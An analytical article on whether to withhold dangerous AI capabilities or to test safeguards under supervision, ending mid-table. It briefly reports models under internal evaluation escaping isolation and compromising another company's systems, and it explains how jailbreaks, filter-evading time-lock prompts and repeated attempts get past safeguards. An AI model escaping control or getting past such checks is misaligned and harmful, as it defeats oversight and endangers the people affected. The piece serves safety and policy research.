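# Withholding dangerous AI capabilities or testing them under supervision: the argument from circumventable safeguards and its reply

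## What dangerous capabilities, safeguards and adversarial testing are

Before each release, companies that build advanced AI models have to decide what to do about abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. One view is that determined people will eventually get past any protection around such a model, so the harmful abilities should stay out of public hands. The opposing view is that people will look for flaws in the protections in any case, so supervised testers should find them first and the results should shape a limited or guarded release. The dispute became practical in 2026, when the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could find unknown flaws in major software and write code to exploit them.

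### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm. Hacking is the plainest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI's model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working exploits. "Critical" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards.

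The biological example is less direct. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable and, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted users as Claude Mythos. Before the June 2026 launch, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised protein models without training for the task. Anthropic worries that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test falls short of showing this, because shell assembly is, by the company's account, the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. But Anthropic went further in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), writing that its assessments showed the model could give a malicious actor significant "uplift".

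Uplift, or capability gain, is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available, so it changes as those tools change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A model would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift if it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, but finding it today provides none because every scanner detects it.

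Hacking and biology are both dual use, meaning that the same ability serves legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that a security team has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it. A criminal also has to find the vulnerability before breaking in. Anthropic cites two examples from biology: makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash.

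For this reason, a ban on a topic cannot separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. The company prohibits writing or debugging malware but treats taking it apart to see how it works as benign. Finding a vulnerability that other widely available models would miss is high-risk, finding one that existing tools already catch is low-risk, and fixing one that somebody has already identified is benign. The high-risk class also includes much ordinary professional work, such as penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a client's systems with permission to show where they are weak. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authority, and the wording of a request seldom establishes either.

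### One request and the layers around a model

A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers stack several because each will fail some of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth". Suppose a penetration tester with an ordinary account asks Fable 5 for a working exploit against a client's server.

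Refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it, so an unusually phrased request may still get through.

The next layer is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. The safeguards cover answers as well as requests, so an innocent-looking question can trigger them if it leads to a dangerous answer. The tester, who asked for an exploit outright, will almost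 certainly trigger them. The system then passes the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and notifies the user.

Monitoring comes later, when someone examines stored traffic. An attack may be detectable only at this stage if the attacker spreads the work over many requests, none of them alarming alone. At launch, Anthropic therefore required all traffic on models of this class to be retained for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Retention was one of the issues customers raised with the company. With the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that keeps the records in storage the customer controls, and allowed eligible customers to go without retention until the system was ready.

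Account checks address who is asking, which the other layers handle badly. At their simplest, they detect and ban malicious users, but they can also give verified users more access. The tester's firm could apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm without one could instead show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. The firm would need a further approval to do work for clients. It would then be allowed to use Mythos to write the exploit that Fable 5 would not.

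### The safety margin and what it costs

A classifier can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Making it stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

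According to Anthropic's early data, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure doesn't show which users were blocked most. The company at first blocked almost everything in biology, and AIChief, an AI news site, described a refusal to discuss mitochondria, a school-level topic. Fortune (2026) noted that users had complained before about over-blocking by Anthropic's filters, and the company conceded at launch that the new ones would block some benign requests. It defended them by saying that the alternative would have been to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

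Anthropic has since narrowed the margin twice. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology requests going to the weaker model. In September it reported around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding product. The August improvement came largely from a classifier that was better at telling health questions from research questions, while part of the September improvement came from a policy change that let the public model look for vulnerabilities but still blocked exploits. A fall in blocked requests does not show whether more harmful ones are getting through. Anthropic says only that it verified that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

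Professional researchers gained little from the August change, because Anthropic continued to limit biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models while it set up an access programme for them. A wide enough margin therefore in effect withholds a capability, since the public can use the model but not its capabilities in biology.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak, also called a bypass or circumvention, is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and unblocks most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

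Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone attacking a company's network has to survey it, get in, and move from one machine to the next, and a jailbreak that works for only one of these steps leaves the attacker to do the rest without the model's help. The safety margin also helps, because a narrow jailbreak may get a user no further than the band of probably harmless requests, where bypassing the safeguards makes little practical difference. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category, though it also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

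A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. If a single unblocked answer revealed a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, it would hardly matter that the technique worked for nothing else. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows assessors to raise a score for this reason.

### Who can use a model, and what its developer can still change

A developer can choose how much access to give to a model. The most closed option is internal use, where only the company's own staff and automated systems work with the model. The developer can still retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. But internal use is not necessarily safe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models under internal evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

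Vetted access means giving a capability only to identified users whom the developer has checked. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which roughly 50 organisations used an early Mythos model to scan their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more places. The Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October, now has three tiers. The lowest is open to individuals who prove their identity. The highest is for teams that test systems such as power grids, with at most 25 users per organisation and a review in collaboration with the US government. Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but it cannot take back what a user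 has already learned or built.

Both arrangements are forms of withholding, which means not making a model or capability available to the public, even if the company or a few vetted parties can use it.

With public access under safeguards, anyone may send requests to the model, but it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer can therefore retrain a classifier, widen the margin or suspend the service after release. Anthropic, for example, suspended Fable 5 for every user on 12 June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls, trained a new classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests, and restored access on 1 July. Suspending a service does not remove copies already made through distillation, in which outsiders collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety risk because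 the copy may circulate without adequate safeguards.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download. Its developer can neither recall it nor control its use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains why the usual safeguards cannot be relied on for such models: basic techniques cheaply remove refusal training, whoever runs the model can disable any classifier that came with it, and the developer cannot repair weaknesses in copies it does not host. That leaves only the measures the developer took before release. Early evidence suggests that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning a dangerous capability while preserving benign ones, but the institute considers it unclear how well this works in practice. A developer who keeps a model closed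 can still release its weights later, whereas releasing them is irreversible.

### Supervised adversarial testing

Supervised adversarial testing, or red teaming, consists of authorised attempts to defeat a model's safeguards or draw out its dangerous capabilities, under agreed rules. It differs from a capability test, which measures what a model can do, generally with its safeguards off. Capability testers may set a model fixed tasks, give it access to a simulated network, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. Anthropic, for instance, measured the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards off. It had the safeguards of Fable 5.1 stress-tested separately by its own staff, two outside organisations and an automated system from the company Gray Swan.

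A release decision needs test results on both capabilities and safeguards. Weak safeguards are not much of a problem on a model that can do little harm, and finding that a model is highly capable doesn't establish whether an ordinary user could reach the capability. The term "red teaming" is used loosely. The UK AI Security Institute's glossary defines it as drawing out dangerous capabilities in a controlled environment, but elsewhere the same report uses it for experts who build jailbreaks. Anyone reading a test result therefore has to check whether the safeguards were on.

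The institute's testers try to extract answers that break a company's policies, much as a real attacker would, but they have permission, and the developer gets their successful attempts so that it can fix the flaws. The institute also doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks. How closely testers are supervised varies a good deal. A government institute may get access to a model before the public does, while a bug bounty invites outside researchers to look for flaws and report them. Anthropic has used both for Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it says its aim is for the company and its partners to be the first to find major jailbreaks, and to fix them before anyone can use them for harm.

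## The two arguments, premise by premise

Anthropic wants to find major jailbreaks before attackers do, and to keep the model in public use while it looks. Advocates of withholding object that there will always be another jailbreak. Each side usually states its case in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims the case depends on.

### The argument for withholding

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

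1. Circumvention premise: people can defeat any safeguard on a dangerous capability.
2. Attacker premise: someone who wants to do harm will in fact defeat it.
3. Harm premise: that person could then do grave harm that would otherwise have been out of reach.
4. Prevention premise: withholding the capability would avert this harm.
5. Conclusion: developers should withhold the capability from the public.

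One can accept the circumvention premise without concluding that dangerous capabilities should be withheld. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how motivated users get round filters and built-in instructions, and concludes that these "offer no reliable protection" against misuse. It suggests legal liability for developers and more capacity for law enforcement, but does not call for an end to public release.

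The circumvention premise is widely accepted in computer security. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from the principle that vulnerabilities will always exist. Defenders therefore try to make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that most adversaries give up or fail. To illustrate the value of stacking safeguards, ARI calculates that if five layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through all five.

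That figure is for a single attempt. An attacker who could make 100,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one with a trick that defeats several layers together would need far fewer. So the step from "can" to "will" depends on how many tries an attacker gets before the developer notices and how badly the attacker wants to succeed. ARI concedes that layered safeguards do little to raise the attacker's risk of punishment, a risk that helps deter burglars.

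All four premises are factual claims, so an advocate of withholding also needs a rule about how much risk to accept in order to reach a decision. The argument changes a good deal depending on which rule the advocate chooses.

The strict version forbids release if any circumvention is possible. It relies almost entirely on the circumvention premise. It doesn't need the attacker premise, because a mere possibility is enough, or the prevention premise, because the rule applies whether or not withholding does any good. It uses the harm premise only to limit the rule to dangerous capabilities. If complete resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, as Anthropic thinks likely, the strict version forbids the public release of every model with such a capability, regardless of test results. It also forbids vetted access, since account checks are safeguards and somebody could steal an account. Anthropic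 argued against something like this rule in June 2026 when, as Virginia Business reported, it objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no ground for cutting off a model with hundreds of millions of users.

The expected-harm version weighs costs against benefits. Let p be the probability that someone gets past the safeguards and mounts an attack, H the harm that would follow, w the share of that harm that withholding would avert, and B the benefit that the public would lose. The developer should then withhold the capability if

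p × H × w > B

This version needs all four premises and a rough size for each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10%, H is 1,000 and B is 20. If withholding would avert half the harm, the left-hand side is 50 and the developer should withhold. If the safeguards and attackers are the same but other models offer attackers nearly the same help, so that withholding would avert only a twentieth of the harm, the left-hand side is 5 and the developer should release.

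Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties, argues along these lines in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, so she thinks restricting the American models does nothing to impede attackers (a very small w). She also thinks defenders would lose a tool that finds flaws, fixes them and tests the fixes (a large B). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar case, according to Fortune (2026). Their reasoning depends on defenders often being able to remove the software vulnerabilities they find. It applies less easily to biology, where learning how to make a virus more dangerous does not make anybody immune to it.

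The precautionary version is for people who think nobody can estimate p. On this version, the prospect of an irreversible catastrophe justifies withholding even when its probability is unknown. The harm premise has to be true in its strongest form, but the circumvention and attacker premises need only be serious possibilities. The prevention premise still matters, because if withholding might also lead to catastrophe, say because defenders could not repair a flaw that attackers then used, the same rule would forbid withholding.

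"Unknown" cannot mean "however small", because the precautionary version would then be nearly as sweeping as the strict one. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh states the principle roughly as a ban on policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. This doesn't specify what likelihood is enough, or whether to judge each release separately or the whole series together. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, thinks the second problem is severe. One more release adds very little risk, so a decision-maker who considers releases one at a time will approve each of them, but might reject the series as a whole. If each release carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, for example, a hundred of them would carry about 9.5%. Given the record on climate change, Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will judge the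 whole series.

### The argument for testing

Supporters of testing reply that people will look for the flaws anyway, so supervised testers should look first. Their premises are these:

1. Discovery premise: supervised testers find the flaws that matter.
2. Repair premise: the developer fixes those flaws in time.
3. Containment premise: the testing is itself safe.
4. Decision premise: the results change release decisions.

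People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weaker one is that testing a model is better than not testing it. The stronger one is that a developer may release a model after testing it and fixing the problems the testers found.

The weak claim needs only three premises, and an advocate of withholding can accept all of them. Testers must find some of the flaws that matter, the testing must not do more damage than it prevents, and the developer must either repair the flaws or take them into account when deciding whether to release. Even a flaw that nobody can repair is worth finding if knowing about it stops a release.

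The strong claim requires much more of the discovery premise, because it depends on the flaws that remain when testing stops. CyberScoop reported Anthropic's statement that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If a model has 100 million users and one in ten thousand spends an hour trying to break it, they will spend 10,000 hours, ten times as many as the testers did. Most will be less skilled than the testers, so comparing hours overstates their chances of finding one. Still, a clean test result cannot justify a release without the further premise that the remaining risk is acceptable.

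*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives an idea of what defending that premise would take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper sketches one based on inability, in which the developer argues that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to, and supports this by showing that the system stays below certain capability "red lines". The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient. The inability argument is hard to make for the models in dispute in 2026, since their own developers consider them capable of giving attackers serious help. A case for releasing them has to rest largely on the safeguards, and therefore on the discovery and repair premises.

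### Testing a model and still withholding it

A choice between supervised testing and unchecked exploitation leaves out a third option, which is to test the model and still withhold it.

The omission matters because outsiders cannot hunt for jailbreaks in a model they cannot access. Some might get access by stealing its parameters or abusing a vetted account, but most of the people who "will look anyway" can look only after the developer has released the model. Their efforts are a good reason to test the model before releasing it, but they don't justify the release itself.

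Vulnerabilities in the world's software exist whether or not a particular model is public, and attackers with other tools are already searching for them. Moussouris argues against tight safeguards on the grounds that bugs do not disappear when a model's guardrails make them harder to find. This is a reason to give the model to people who can repair software, but not to everyone. A May 2026 letter from members of the US House of Representatives asked the National Cyber Director to expand controlled access for "trusted defenders" (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Moussouris wants that access to be broad and to come as fast as possible, so even people who agree that defenders should have access may disagree about how many to include.

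Once testing and release are separate decisions, the weak claim conflicts with the argument for withholding only if the testing itself is too dangerous. The strong claim conflicts with it more often. Someone who holds the strict version will reject release whatever the test results. Someone who goes by expected harm doesn't disagree with the strong claim in principle, because both positions use the same test results, and any disagreement would be about the size of p, H, w and B. For the precautionary version, tests could in principle resolve the conflict by showing that the likelihood of catastrophe is below the threshold. This would be hard to show, because testers have to guess about the attacks they didn't try.

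### A climb to Armageddon

Both arguments assume that any safeguard, however flawed, does some good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, argue that it may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

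The argument about AI has the same structure. A safety failure will occur (the Certain Failure premise). The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be (Getting Worse). Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at that first failure (Comparison). Since we should not do what we expect to make things worse (Common Decency), we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions such as door locks and sterile surgical instruments, which do not help the danger grow.

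Safeguards used to justify a release fit this pattern fairly well. Fable 5's over-cautious filters are an example if, as Anthropic maintained, they let the company release a more capable model to the public sooner. Testing can work the same way. Fixing minor jailbreaks removes small, early failures, and a clean test result makes the next, more capable release easier to justify.

The argument also counts against some kinds of withholding. A developer that keeps a model from the public but uses it internally to build stronger ones is still increasing capabilities, so its first failure, perhaps a theft or an escape, may do more harm, like a climber's fall from a greater height. One forum reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main safety measure people argue for is pausing or halting development, which the climbing example matches very poorly. A climber who stops does not gain height,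 so the Comparison premise is false of a pause that holds.

Another reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. It relies most heavily on the assumption called Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues point out that making disasters rarer through safeguards doesn't answer the argument, because a longer wait means a worse disaster. An optimist has to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Second, safety gets steeply harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. Third, even if AI strengthens protection and attack equally, the balance between them will still fluctuate, and one period when attack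 has the advantage may be enough to cause a disaster.

These are good reasons to expect safeguards to fail sometimes, but much weaker reasons to be certain of a failure that kills 10,000 people, which would require the attacker and harm premises to be certain as well. If disaster is less than certain, a safeguard can be worth having even though it encourages developers to release more dangerous models. For example, if it halves the probability of disaster but leads the developer to release a model that would make the disaster one and a half times as bad, expected harm still falls by a quarter.

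*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models catastrophe probabilistically, as a monthly hazard that rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Over a limited period, such a hazard does not necessarily make catastrophe certain. For instance, a constant 1% monthly hazard comes to about 17% over 18 months, the length of the model's period of rapid AI progress at full speed. In the model, a lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but also spends more months there. The model covers catastrophic failures and loss of control over AI, so it does not directly measure the risk from jailbreaks.

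Another reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call Mitigation, accepts that the climber will fall and tries to soften the landing. They concede most to this reply. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she fell, so using them could be a great idea even if she got higher. Some AI safeguards are like these handles. For example, a developer that can ban an account or suspend a service limits how long anyone can exploit a jailbreak. But Cappelen and colleagues worry that mitigation may make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose damage grows with the square of a model's power. A failure that is certain to happen at level 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely at level 1 or level 9, the average level is still 5, but the average damage is 41 units.

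A further reply, Holism, is that we should count the harm from later failures as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but is plainly right because 430,000 people die instead of 432,000. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that prevents many lesser crimes may be worth having even if it makes the first great disaster bigger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that later AI disasters are not fixed in advance, and that the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

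Taken as advice, that answer comes close to letting small accidents happen so that people learn from them. Vredenburgh objects to a related strategy, which is to deploy AI and hope for accidents. A regulator who tolerates weak safety measures to win support for a ban uses the people harmed as a mere means. The plan is also unreliable, since the accident has to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not so bad that it threatens humanity.

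Developers can do most about the Comparison premise, because it concerns their own behaviour. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a simple case in which the premise fails. A lab commits to a fixed level of capabilities and a baseline of safety work, and outsiders then add more safety work. The lab cannot respond by taking more risk, so the extra work raises the chance of survival. In practice, labs respond to one another and to others' safety work. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, people who feel safer usually offset only part of the benefit by taking more risk, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but competition can lead companies to offset more of it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two states and examines how their willingness to cut corners varies with their relative knowledge, the trade-off between safety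 and performance, and the enmity between them.

The climbing argument applies to a release if the developer would have held the model back without the safeguard. It does not apply if the developer would have released the same model anyway, because the safeguard then did not lead to the release of a stronger model. Where the argument applies, the developer has to show that the safeguard reduces the probability of disaster by more than the stronger model adds to the damage.

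## Can every safeguard be circumvented?

The premise that every safeguard can be circumvented does not specify how much work that takes. Almost anyone can get past a safeguard that a published trick defeats in ten minutes, but few people can get past one that takes a specialist several weeks, and the developer then has time to notice. Theorists have tried to prove whether every safeguard can be circumvented, and testers have measured how much effort it takes.

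### What the impossibility proofs establish

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether safety training can make a model immune to hostile prompts. They describe a model as a mixture of two components:

P = α × B + (1 − α) × G

Here B is the component that behaves badly, G is the component that behaves well, and α is the weight of B before the user types anything. Safety training makes α small. But the weights shift as the model processes a prompt, and Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a prompt that shifts almost all the weight to B.

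The main assumptions are that α is greater than zero and that the two components stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from B carries, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence (β) that it came from B and not from G. B must also go on behaving badly whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score can be no higher than some negative number γ. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε, and its length in sentences is

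(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The required prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm, so reducing α through safety training lengthens the prompt slowly. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With the values least favourable to the attacker (30 and 5) and ε at 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of about seven sentences, even though the component's initial weight is then roughly one in ten trillion.

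The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero. A strict enough limit on the length of prompts would also help. The theorem covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the answer.

The length of a prompt also doesn't show how hard it is to find. Three sentences of 20 words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, allow 10^240 combinations. Wolf and colleagues give a method for constructing the prompt, and it worked on Llama 2, but they had to use a stand-in for B because there is no natural way to extract the real component. The behaviours they elicited were a personality trait and an attitude to immigration, which doesn't show that the method could get a closed model to help with a weapon.

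*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a different proof, about the filters around a model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In a classic puzzle, the solver has to compute r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and that extra computers do not speed this up.

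Ball and colleagues prove that if such puzzles exist, there is a model, and a way of writing prompts for it, that makes harmful prompts indistinguishable from innocent ones to any filter much faster than the model. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the hidden request, but the filter does not. The assumption about speed is realistic, because developers run filters on all their traffic and want them to use little compute.

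The assumption about the model is less realistic. Ball and colleagues prove that an unfilterable model exists, not that every model is unfilterable. Their model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. They concede that this may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real. In 2016, for example, thieves used a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Other versions of the proof defeat much more powerful filters, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

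Their result for output filters holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a known weapon are probably closer to the easy case, but harm in dual-use computer code is often harder to recognise.

Both proofs give good reason not to promise perfect protection. But neither shows that every safeguard now in use can be broken, or how much effort breaking one would take. Ball and colleagues also limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, whereas the first stage of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reads the model's internal activations.

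### Repeated attempts

The step from "can" to "will" usually relies on persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt who makes 5,000 attempts has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

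The formula assumes that an attacker can keep trying freely and that p never changes. Account bans make repeated attempts harder. If the developer bans each account after 20 attempts, the attacker needs 250 accounts to make 5,000 attempts. Someone who can obtain only ten accounts gets 200 attempts and has about an 18% chance of success.

Suppose the developer repairs the safeguard as it learns from attacks, halving p after every 500 attempts. The expected number of successes is then 0.5 in the first 500 attempts, 0.25 in the next 500, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. The chance of at least one success levels off at about 63%. Even a safeguard that never becomes perfect may therefore survive indefinitely if the developer improves it fast enough.

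Attempts are also not independent, which can help attackers or defenders. Attackers learn from their failures, and one who succeeds can share the method with people who would never have found it. But 5,000 variations on an idea that the classifier already detects are little more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI hypothesises that an attacker seeking to cause biological harm would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If so, frequent refusals and bans would be a real obstacle even if the occasional answer got through. If each attempt had a probability p = 0.001 of success, an attacker who needed 50 separate answers would need about 50,000 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle until the developer notices it, which is why most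 serious testing concentrates on finding one.

Few real values for p are available, but Anthropic has published some for its "constitutional classifiers", which it trains on examples generated from a written set of rules. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a demonstration of the first version. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since rebuilt the system several times. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an implementation of the older design with three newer ones by asking red-teamers to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack elicited answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected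 model would give.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk flaws in the older design in about 695,000 attempts. They found one in the newest design over about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. If each attempt has a 1 in 198,000 chance of finding such a flaw, an attacker would have about a 2.5% chance of finding one in 5,000 attempts and would need about 137,000 attempts for an even chance. The newest design blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older one, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. It also needed only 3.5% as much extra computing power as the older design.

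These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on one success. If the new system had been no better than the old one, the testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one flaw or none. The attempts were also not independent, since the successful attack took 30 hours to develop. A bounty programme may also miss flaws that others find. On an intermediate version of the system, no participant found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

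### How long experts need

The best evidence that every safeguard can be circumvented comes from outside specialists. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested up to October 2025. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would have given it. Some attacks that get past safeguards do make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively.

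The institute also found that safeguards had become much harder to circumvent between two models released six months apart. It tested both with requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later model required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

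A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, and the ratio depends heavily on how poorly defended the earlier one was. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, calls attack time a rough measure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, he adds that the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress. A seven-hour attack time would deter a casual user but not a criminal group or a government.

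Results from 2026 support this reading. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. This took them six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working over long tasks in which the model used tools, and did not appear to reduce its hacking ability. OpenAI says that it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure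 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks as the most recent of its kind, but does not say who found it or when.

Fable 5 is the closest to an exception. Its testers reported no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours, though there was an alleged narrow one. That is a good result, but it covers one model over a limited time, and the institute's record gives little reason to expect that specialists with more time would fail.

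### What a jailbreak costs

Hours of expert work are difficult to compare across developers because each test uses different questions and attackers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that also tests unreleased models for developers, tried to solve this by attacking four leading models in the same way in the week of 13 July 2026. The team collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

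The team used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least half. They tried the combinations that passed on 24 more requests, again requiring success on at least half, and then on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

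| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
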